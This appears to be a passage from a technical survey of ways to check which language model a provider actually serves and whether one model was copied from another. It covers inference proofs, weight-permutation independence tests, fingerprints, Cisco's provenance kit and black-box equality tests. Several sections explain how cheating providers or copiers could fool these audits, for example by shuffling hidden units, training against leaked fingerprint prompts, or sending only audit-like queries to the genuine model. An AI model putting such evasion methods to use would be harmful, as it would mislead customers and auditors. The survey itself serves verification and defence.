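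Sable and FlashProve run on different chips and prove different statements. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. By default, FlashProve processes a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next one. At 111 tokens per second, that is about nine seconds of chip time for each checked token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard.

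Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A provider could save money by proving only a random sample of answers, provided the sample was chosen after the answers were fixed. If proving an answer costs 50 times as much as computing it, proving 1% of answers would raise the computing bill by half.

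Protocols that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals only those along selected paths through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a pass of Llama-2-7B.

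### What the commitment must be tied to

Gong and colleagues showed that a provider can produce a valid proof without running a meaningful model of the advertised size. The proof covers whichever weights the provider committed to, so the commitment has to be tied to the original model's weights and architecture. *NanoZK* (2026) requires the verifier to compare the commitment with the announced model's identity before accepting a proof.

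For an open model, Sable's commitment is a digest that anyone can recompute from the published weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to sign the commitment, and users would have to trust the developer about what it contains. Sable is also unsuitable for closed models because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

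Linking a proof to the original model also requires checking how the weights were converted. These proofs work on integers, while developers usually release weights as floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. Sable therefore produces proofs for an integer version of the model, which is a quantized derivative. On Wikipedia text, the integer version's most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions. The effect on tasks was smaller. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit versions on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. Sable's conversion is deterministic, so a user with the original weights can repeat it and confirm that the commitment matches.

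### Rerunning the query

Even someone who has the weights can't replace these methods by asking the same question on a trusted machine and comparing the answers, because machines running the same model can give different answers. The cause is rounding, as it was when converting files. With three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Graphics chips add in different orders depending on the chip model, the software and how many other requests they are handling at that moment. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after it may then differ.

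*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. Special software can make results repeatable on one type of chip, but providers use many types.

Karvonen and colleagues get round this by not writing a new answer. The verifier runs the original once over the provider's finished text and checks each token in its place, so an early difference can't derail the rest. Much serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

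total = score + temperature × noise

Temperature is the setting for how much randomness to allow. If the provider reveals its random seed, the verifier can recreate the noise exactly and measure how far the provider's token falls below the verifier's top choice. If "blue" scores 5.31 with the noise included and the provider returned "azure" at 5.30, rounding could easily explain the difference, but a token at 3.1 would be suspicious. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

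More than 98% of tokens matched between honest machines that shared a seed. Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as the area under a curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, considering only thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches. The test detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. When only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits, detection was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A single short answer is weak evidence because more than 95% of tokens often still match after such small changes.

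The test did worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from two types of chip. At the 1% false-positive limit, it couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that affected 1% of tokens. It could detect both when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. For this model, one legitimate software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit memory setting did. The researchers left that package out of their main set of honest runs, so a provider using it could fail the test without cheating. The error rates are therefore meaningful only once someone has decided which differences are acceptable.

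*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network. It combines a calculated bound on the operation's rounding error with the errors measured on representative inputs. It doesn't carry the bounds from one operation to the next, which would be impractical in a deep network.

A second version of DiFR compares compressed internal values that the provider sends with its answer. It needs no shared seed and detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. But matching values show only that the original processed the text, and a provider could write the answer with a cheap model and then run the original over it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing, because the provider has to run the original anyway. But they also say that models often process finished text three to five times faster than they generate it, so a dishonest provider might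 still save money.

### Providers that do not cooperate

To use hardware attestation, a provider has to install the right chips and release their reports, while proofs of which model ran require it to commit to its weights and generate the proofs. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model has no reason to do either. Refusal isn't evidence of cheating, though, since an honest provider may not want the expense.

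Rerunning needs less help, because a user of an open model can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on outside providers of Llama 3.1 8B. The check can catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could serve the original only when the temperature is zero and something cheaper otherwise. A failed check shows only that the answers don't fit the claimed model and settings, not which model produced them.

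## Comparing the weights of two models

Rerunning a query can show that a provider's answers fit the original model, but it doesn't help identify a fine-tuned copy, because its maker deliberately changed the answers. An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can test whether the two models share an origin. Further training changes the values of the weights but mostly preserves their arrangement, and models trained from separate starting points almost never share an arrangement.

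### Why separately trained models differ

Before training a model from scratch, a developer sets its weights to random numbers. Each training step then changes those numbers slightly. Two runs that start from different random numbers therefore end with different weights, even if they use the same data and the finished models answer equally well.

The random start also determines which part of the model does which job. Most of a language model's weights are in feed-forward layers. Each one takes a list of numbers, computes several thousand intermediate values, called hidden units, and combines them into an output. Each hidden unit has one row of incoming weights and one column of outgoing weights. For example, if unit 7 responds to French text and unit 12 to dates, and someone swaps their rows and columns, the layer's output stays exactly the same, but unit 12 now responds to French. A feed-forward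 layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, which can be arranged in 11,008 × 11,007 × … × 1 orders without changing the model's answers. Ordinary training doesn't favor any of these orders, so the random start determines which one the model has.

Fine-tuning starts with the original model's units in their existing order, and nothing in the process tends to rearrange them. If unit 7 detects French, it may get better or worse at this, but it stays at position 7. Unit 7 of a fine-tuned model therefore resembles unit 7 of the original more than it resembles any other unit, while unit 7 of an independently trained model has no special resemblance to the original's unit 7.

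### An exact test of independence

Zhu and colleagues turned this difference into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that models A and B began from separate random weights. The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar A and B are, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The result is a relabelled copy of A that gives the same answers.
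3. Measure how similar the relabelled copy is to B, and repeat with fresh shuffles until there are T copies.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A itself is, and compute p = (1 + count) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, A's random initialization was as likely to lead to any of the relabelled copies as to A itself. A is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all T + 1 versions, so the p-value is exact. If B descends from A, shuffling destroys the copies' resemblance to B, and A ranks first.

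With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 1/100, however obvious the relationship between A and B. It reaches that minimum when no copy is as similar to B as A is. Reaching one in a million would take 999,999 copies, and the software would have to compare each one with B across billions of weights.

To remove this limit, Zhu and colleagues measure how well the order of the units agrees. Their software computes the cosine similarity between every unit in A and every unit in B. This is 1 for two rows of weights that point in the same direction and close to 0 for two unrelated rows. The software then pairs each unit in A with one in B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Finally it computes Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

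r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the gap between unit i's position in A and its partner's position in B. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, all the gaps are zero and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 instead pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared gaps add up to 26 and r is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

If two models are independent, every pairing of their units is equally likely, so r follows a known distribution and the software can calculate the p-value from a formula without making any copies. With five units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 tries. With 11,008 units, a correlation of only 0.1 has a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. Because the units of each layer can be shuffled separately, the layers provide independent tests, and a standard formula (Fisher's method) combines their p-values into one.

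Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The models fall into six families, each with its own random start, and form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The test using weight distance and 99 relabelled copies gave all 69 related pairs the minimum p-value of 0.01. The test using matching gave them all 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the software's ordinary number format. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which share an architecture but not a random start, had a p-value of 0.36.

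Llemma was one of the detected derivatives, despite its 750 billion tokens of further training. The matching test also linked the leaked Miqu-70B model to Llama 2-70B.

Such small p-values make large searches practical. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹², the expected number of false matches among 2.9 million unrelated models is about 0.000003. Few of those models would have the right architecture for this test, but among those that do, false matches from chance alone are not a concern.

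Similar training didn't produce a false match either. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture (OLMo) on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The matching test on the weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, showing no sign of a relationship.

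Comparing the models' behaviour would have been misleading. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, yet its next-token probabilities differ more from Llama 2's than the first Llama model's do, even though Meta trained that model separately. Raw distances between weights can also mislead, as earlier researchers had found that some related pairs were further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ranking the distance against those for relabelled copies works better because it puts every pair on a common scale.

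### What the test assumes

The p-value is exact if two assumptions hold for one of the models, normally the original. The random starting weights must not favour any position, and training must treat all hidden units alike. Standard methods satisfy both assumptions. Setting a different learning rate for each unit according to its position would break the second.

The test requires no assumptions about how the other model was trained. A developer can therefore trust a small p-value without trusting that model's maker, and an honest maker who uses unusual training methods is no more likely to be falsely accused than one who uses standard methods.

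A large p-value is much less informative than a small one, because someone can fine-tune a stolen model and then shuffle its hidden units, which hides its relationship to the original without changing its answers. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture, so it doesn't work on a copy with fewer units per layer.

### A version for disguised and truncated copies

Zhu and colleagues' second test makes no assumptions about training. It relies on the fact that each hidden unit in a Llama-style layer has two rows of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights. The unit computes one number from each row, passes the gate's number through a fixed function, and multiplies the two results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both rows together, or the layer's output changes.

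The software runs the same text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by the gate values and once by the up values. If one model descends from the other, both pairings recover whatever shuffle was applied to the units, whereas the pairings are unrelated if the models are independent. The test score comes from the Spearman correlation between the two pairings.

The second test lacks the first test's guarantee. Its score is not a proven p-value, and Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that no one can disguise the gate rows without moving the up rows in the same way. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. But with 32 layers per pair, there were only about 4,500 single-layer scores, too few to confirm that a score of 10⁻⁶⁰ is really that improbable for unrelated models. Still, every related pair scored at or below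 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, far below the unrelated pairs.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a determined copier by taking Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replacing one feed-forward layer at a time with a layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still linked each of the 32 replacements to the corresponding layer of Llama 2. The weakest score was about 10⁻²⁶, for a replacement that had not learned to imitate the original well.

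The test can also compare individual layers, which shows where the parts of a truncated copy came from. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.2-3B has 28, giving 896 possible pairings. Zhu and colleagues counted a pairing as a match if it scored below 10⁻⁴, so chance should produce about 0.09 false matches in total. The matches identified which layers of the larger model Meta had used to start the smaller one. Zhu and colleagues did the same for Llama 3.2-1B. In the first layer, Meta had cut the hidden units from 14,336 to 8,192, and the units it kept came from throughout the original layer.

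Testing each weight matrix separately can show that only some parts of a model were copied, which a single score for the whole model would hide. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model, took some of its parts from Mistral-7B. In the first layer, one attention matrix (which helps control how the model draws on earlier tokens) matched Mistral's with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹. The gate and up matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, which give no evidence of copying.

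Some older architectures have no gate weights, so Zhu and colleagues train a small Llama-style layer to imitate each model's own layer, then compare the imitations. The comparison gave about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor.

### Fingerprints from internal activity

Other researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces after each layer. A fingerprint built from these doesn't require the two models' weights to line up, so it might still work after changes that make a direct comparison of weights fail.

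Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared both kinds of fingerprint on the same models. They took seven families, each with eight versions, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized ones. Comparing two source models per family with all the others gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The methods included:

- PCS, which takes the cosine similarity of the two models' weights as they stand;
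- ICS, which multiplies certain grids of weights together so that any reordering of units cancels out;
- REEF, which compares hidden states at one layer;
- AttnDiff, which compares changes in attention;
- TrFP, their own method, which follows how the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

The table gives similarity scores, where 1 means identical fingerprints. The pruned model is Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, which its makers cut from Llama-2-7B and then trained further. In the last column, an unrelated pair counts as rejected if it scored below 0.5.

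| Method | Fine-tuned (Llemma) | Pruned | Quantized (three models) | Merged (three parents) | Unrelated pairs, average | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.51 | 0.02 | Cannot compare | 1.00 | 0.03 | 100% |
| ICS | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01–1.00 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.00 | 100% |
| REEF | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73–0.85 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.73 | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.75 | 28.6% |
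| TrFP | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.25 | 100% |

PCS and ICS never matched unrelated models, but they missed some heavily changed derivatives. At the 0.5 threshold, PCS missed 7 of the 84 related pairs it could compare, and ICS missed 6 of 98. REEF and AttnDiff found every related pair but also matched most or all of the unrelated pairs.

REEF and AttnDiff give wrong results partly because they compare models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two models represent the same prompts as similar. CKA ignores the order of the hidden dimensions, so shuffling them doesn't change the result. But it also discards the accidental arrangement that distinguishes one training run from another.

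Tang and colleagues found two problems with CKA. The first is that it inflates scores when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Two unrelated sets of random numbers, for 200 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, scored 0.976, and a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. The second is that unrelated models score high even after the correction. Scores among seven such models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training makes models more alike. Models that learn from similar text apparently come to sort it in similar ways. With the corrected formula, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated, than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

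TrFP compares how two models' hidden states change across layers, rather than comparing the states directly. For each prompt and layer, it records how much the layer changes the hidden state relative to the state's size, how that compares with the previous layer, and how far the state has moved from where it began. These measurements stay the same if the dimensions are reordered. TrFP separated all 98 related pairs from all 672 unrelated ones, but the unrelated pairs come from only 21 pairings of model families, so they are weaker evidence about false matches than 672 independent pairs would be.

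### Conflicting results for the same method

AttnDiff performed much better in the paper that introduced it. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and record how the change shifts the model's attention across all its layers. In their tests, derivatives of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.98 after fine-tuning and at least 0.98 after pruning, and a merged model scored between 0.96 and 1.00 against its three parents. They report an AUC of 0.988 for telling 36 related models from 33 unrelated ones.

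In their own figures, AttnDiff's accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25, AttnDiff found all 36 related models but wrongly matched 8 of the 33 unrelated ones. At 0.90, it made no false matches but missed 8 related models. Tang and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to every method, which put AttnDiff at a disadvantage because even its unrelated pairs averaged 0.75, compared with 0.99 for its related pairs. A higher threshold would have rejected more of the unrelated pairs, but an investigator has to choose the threshold before knowing which models are related.

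The bias that Tang and colleagues identified probably also affects AttnDiff, which for Llama-2-7B compares 3,072 measurements over only 60 pairs of sentences. Zhang and colleagues themselves noticed that unrelated models looked more similar with 15 pairs or fewer, which is the effect this bias would produce.

A high AttnDiff score should therefore be compared with the scores of unrelated models. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama 2 and was trained on the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Zhang and colleagues report that its similarity scores with these two are about 0.80 and 0.79, and count this as partial success in tracing its sources. But unrelated models averaged 0.75 in Tang and colleagues' test, so those scores are weak evidence that FuseLLM-7B is connected to either model.

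The two groups also disagree about other methods, and each found its own method best overall. For CodeLlama and its ancestor Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues report an ICS score of 0.51, while Tang and colleagues report 0.02. For the pruned Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, REEF scored 0.97 in one paper and 0.57 in the other. Scores evidently depend on implementation details, so a threshold from one paper may not work with another group's software. Zhu and colleagues' exact test doesn't have this problem, because its false-positive rate follows from the shuffling and needs no calibration on example models.

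### Fingerprints from refusals

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by how it responds internally to harmful requests. At each layer, they average the hidden states for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. They average these directions over the middle layers and compare two models by the cosine similarity of the results.

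Across seven original models, quantized copies scored 0.97 to 0.99 against their originals. Adapters scored 0.80 to 0.96, full fine-tunes 0.68 to 0.93 and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. Independently trained models scored close to zero. In a larger test, the method assigned all 76 derivatives to the correct family out of six. That test included no pruned or distilled models, which are harder to match to their originals. A pruned derivative of Llama 3.1-8B scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against other derivatives of the same model, and a distilled one mostly scored 0.53 to 0.63. Two models altered to stop them refusing requests scored about 0.5 against their originals.

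Xu and Sheng's method probably separates unrelated models so cleanly because independently trained models arrange their hidden dimensions differently, which has little to do with refusal. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. Direct comparison of weights also relies on these differences, which come from random initialization, so both methods should be vulnerable to the same attack. A copier who consistently reordered the hidden dimensions would leave the model's refusals intact but scramble the direction that Xu and Sheng measure.

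Reordering takes little computation because it needs no retraining. When Tang and colleagues reordered every part of Llama-3.1-8B that allows it, PCS fell to 0.04, while ICS, REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP all stayed above 0.99. A copier who knows the method can also train a model to evade it. Tang and colleagues trained two models to lower their TrFP similarity, which fell towards −1 on the attacker's own prompts but stayed above 0.5 on prompts the attacker hadn't seen. In a similar test of AttnDiff on one pair of models, similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.74 on leaked prompts and stayed near 0.99 on fresh ones. Owners who use these methods should keep their prompts secret and replace any that leak. Both experiments were short, so a copier with more time and computing power might do better.

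### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* packages several of these ideas as free software that runs on an ordinary processor. It first compares the two models' configuration files. If those don't settle the matter, it reads the weights and computes five measures of similarity:

- the pattern of similarities among the weights that represent different tokens;
- the distribution of those weights' sizes;
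- the small normalisation layers, which rescale values between the main steps and change little in fine-tuning;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- a comparison of corresponding layers' weights.

The kit combines the five into a score from 0 to 1. It also compares the tokenizers but leaves them out of the decision, because separately trained models often share one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, both use the tokenizer of a third model, GPT-NeoX.

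On Cisco's benchmark of 111 pairs, the kit classified 96.4% correctly at a threshold of 0.70. Help Net Security reports 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, meaning the kit found 52 of the 55 related pairs and wrongly matched one of the 56 unrelated pairs. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes. One involved distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers and half the width, and others involved rebuilding a model's vocabulary before training it further on specialist text. Cisco calls these fundamental limits of comparing weights. That explanation fits the three missed derivatives better than the false match, in which neither model came from the other.

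These figures probably overstate the kit's accuracy, because Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each measure should count. A fair test would use different pairs. The false-match rate is also very uncertain. One error in 56 is about 1.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from under 0.1% to nearly 10%. The kit can also search a database of about 150 base models. At a 1.8% false-match rate, comparing an unrelated model with every entry would produce two or three false matches, though the kit first narrows the search by size.

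According to the kit's documentation, the first stage gives the verdict "Confirmed Match" when two configuration files are similar enough, without considering the weights. But a developer can train a new model from scratch with another model's exact configuration, as Zhu and colleagues did with their two OLMo models. Cisco itself says that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. Cisco also reports that the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, but a user who sees a confirmed match should still check the score from the weights.

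Chang and colleagues used only that score when they applied the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They looked at each model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue but 20.9% of the neighbours of the 22 Nemotron models that NVIDIA documents as starting from Qwen weights. They made up 11.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights, and none of the neighbours of those built on Llama. This ordering fits the documented history. The 20.9% is not a detection rate, because other Nemotron models with the same Qwen ancestry can also be among the 15 nearest.

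### Which model came first

None of these methods can determine which of two related models is the parent. Distances and fingerprint scores are the same whether A is compared with B or B with A. A tiny p-value is equally consistent with B descending from A, A descending from B, or both descending from a third model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish these cases. In their results, for example, Vicuna and CodeLlama are related only because both come from Llama 2.

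It is hard to tell from the difference between two models' weights which model was derived from the other. If fine-tuning turns A into B = A + Δ, then A = B − Δ, and the difference is equally large either way. A LoRA adapter leaves a distinctive difference, because Δ is the product of two narrow matrices, but −Δ has the same form.

Some changes can indicate which model is the copy because they destroy information. Rounding a 16-bit model to 4 bits discards digits that nobody can recover from the 4-bit file. If rounding model A to 4 bits reproduces model B exactly, B is almost certainly the copy. Pruning also suggests which model came first, since deleting 6,144 of a layer's 14,336 hidden units is simple, while growing the smaller layer into the larger one would mean inventing the missing units. But developers sometimes enlarge models, so size alone doesn't show which is the original.

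A third related model can narrow the possibilities. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model M into models A and B, moving its weights by distances of 3 and 4. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated changes are nearly at right angles, so A and B end up about 5 apart (since 3² + 4² = 5²). Anyone who measures the three distances can infer that M lies between A and B. But the distances would be the same if someone had fine-tuned A into M and someone else had fine-tuned M into B, or if the chain had run from B to A, so they don't show which model came first.

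Other evidence has to show which model is the original. Chang and colleagues took the direction of descent from release documents and state that their similarity measurements can't determine it. Under Cisco's rulebook, statistical similarity isn't enough even to establish that two models are linked. The rulebook requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative outside analysis.

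Trustworthy dates can help show which model came first. A signature in a public log shows that a developer had certain weights by a certain day, which rules out copying from a model trained later. It doesn't rule out a shared ancestor, and the first company to publish may itself have copied an unreleased model. A developer who trained from scratch can also show saved weights from the random start through to the finished model. The early ones are harder for a copier to produce, because someone who began with the finished weights would have to fabricate them.

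## Comparing a service's answers with the original's

A customer who reaches a model through an endpoint can't compare weights, and most providers supply neither attestation nor proof. The customer can still put the same questions to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the original, then compare the answers. The trusted copy can run on the customer's own machine if the model is open, but it has to be the developer's service if the model is closed.

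An equality test compares how often each model gives each possible answer. A small p-value here is evidence of a difference, unlike in the independence tests on weights.

### How the test measures a difference

Counting answers works when there are only a few, as with the name of a colour. It fails for ordinary text. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two 50-token answers from the same model are rarely identical, and a test that counted exact repeats would have almost nothing to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this by giving credit for partial agreement. Their procedure has four steps:

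1. Pick prompts at random from a fixed set and collect the same number of answers from the original and from the endpoint, with the same settings.
2. Score every pair of answers to the same prompt by k, the share of positions at which both have the same token. A function that scores the similarity of two texts in this way is called a string kernel.
3. Combine the scores into one distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
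4. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce.

If y and y′ are two of the original's answers, and z and z′ are two of the endpoint's, the distance is

MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

Suppose two answers from the original agree at 24% of positions on average, two answers from the endpoint agree at 32%, and an answer from the original and one from the endpoint agree at 22%. The MMD is 0.24 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.12. If the endpoint ran the original, all three averages would be about 24% and the MMD would be close to zero.

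For the last step, the software can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the same sizes as before and recompute the MMD. If both sets came from the same model, the labels "original" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and the real MMD should look like one of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one. If five of 1,000 shuffles reach the real value, p is 0.005. At a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is the value that only one shuffle in 20 exceeds. For their main results, Gao and colleagues instead drew both groups from the original model, repeating this 1,000 times. That requires many more answers from the original but can give the test more power.

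This kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. For example, one model might answer "red car" half the time and "blue boat" the other half, while another splits its answers equally between "red boat" and "blue car". Each word appears at each position equally often in both models' answers, so the MMD is zero, and collecting more answers wouldn't help the auditor tell the models apart. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels without it needed far more answers to detect the changes that providers actually make.

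### What a pass means

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on altered copies of five models. Each test asked the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per snippet. The median power was 77.4% across copies with lower precision and copies with a watermark (a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its text). With the same kind of Wikipedia prompts, the test also detected a copy of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code.

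Results vary widely between models, which the median doesn't show. The table gives the percentage of tests that reported a difference. The last column is for the original compared with itself, so any difference reported there is a false positive.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
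| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B no more often than it flagged the original, so an endpoint that served this copy would nearly always pass. A pass therefore means only that the test found no difference on these prompts at this sample size. The endpoint may still be running different weights from the original's.

The choice of prompts can change the result. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies sold four of Meta's Llama models. Groq's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed when the prompts were Wikipedia text or general instructions but failed when they were programming problems.

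Of the 31 endpoints, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, including four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. The rule was lenient. An endpoint could pass by matching the weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and it failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it at the 1% level. The company Together, which Liang co-founded (a connection the paper declares), had disclosed that it quantized its models, yet its endpoints passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

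These results describe services as they were that summer. A failure didn't show what the provider had changed, but the size of the MMD roughly indicates how much the answers differed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's, about as far as OpenAI's unrelated GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A large MMD doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, though. On the programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps, partly because two models can fail the same problem with different wrong code.

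### Queries that look like ordinary traffic

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual behaviour for a customer. A dishonest provider could watch for such repeats, send them to the original and serve everyone else something cheaper. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. They took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that an audit would look like normal use. (This team is not the Zhu and colleagues whose independence test compares two models' weights.)

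The auditor runs the original model 100 times on each prompt, using their own machine. The software then scores all 101 answers, including the service's, by how predictable they are under the original model. At every token, the original ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and lower-ranked tokens raise the score.

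Next, the software works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the original's 100. If 30 of them score lower and four tie, it picks a random point between 0.30 and 0.34. When the endpoint runs the original, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A copy that chose surprising tokens too often would have too many positions near 1. The software sorts the n positions from lowest, r₁, to highest, rₙ, and measures their departure from even spacing with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

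ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

A value too large for evenly spread positions to produce by chance is evidence of a different model.

Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the MMD test at 100 queries each, fewer than Gao and colleagues had used. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered copy from none to all and averaged the power over that range. For 4-bit copies, the rank test averaged 0.64 on Llama-3.2-3B against 0.63 for the MMD test, 0.59 against 0.50 on Mistral-7B, and 0.39 against 0.21 on Gemma-2-9B. Both tests mostly missed 8-bit copies, with averages of 0.16 or less. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test.

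The rank test can't audit a closed model because it needs the original's weights to compute the probabilities behind its scores. Zhu and colleagues also didn't try it against a provider that knew the method. Such a provider could use the original only for prompts that were likely to reveal the substitution.

### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A provider can save money by replacing the model on only some requests. Gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one endpoint, can easily divert a fraction of their traffic this way, so customers still get mostly genuine answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents IRIS, a method that estimates how many queries it takes to detect such substitution.

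IRIS prompts the service for random strings, such as 16 random bits. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain openings or alternating too regularly. A classifier trained on strings from known models scores how untypical each string is of the original, and a string counts as a hit if its score passes a threshold.

Let ε be the share of requests that the provider diverts, and q the chance that a diverted answer produces a hit. In one test, the original was a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters at 16 bits, the substitute was its 4-bit copy, and q was 42%. If the provider diverts 10% of requests, each query has a 0.10 × 0.42 = 4.2% chance of catching a diverted answer. The chance that m queries all fail to do so is 0.958ᵐ, which drops below 5% at 70 queries. IRIS uses a simpler and slightly more cautious formula, in which δ is the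 acceptable chance of missing the substitution:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q) = ln 20 / (0.10 × 0.42) ≈ 71.3

Rounding up gives 72 queries. Halving either rate doubles that number, as shown in the table of queries needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit from a diverted answer.

| Share diverted | Every diverted answer recognisable | 42% recognisable | 10% recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 15 | 60 |
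| 10% | 30 | 72 | 300 |
| 5% | 60 | 143 | 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 714 | 2,996 |

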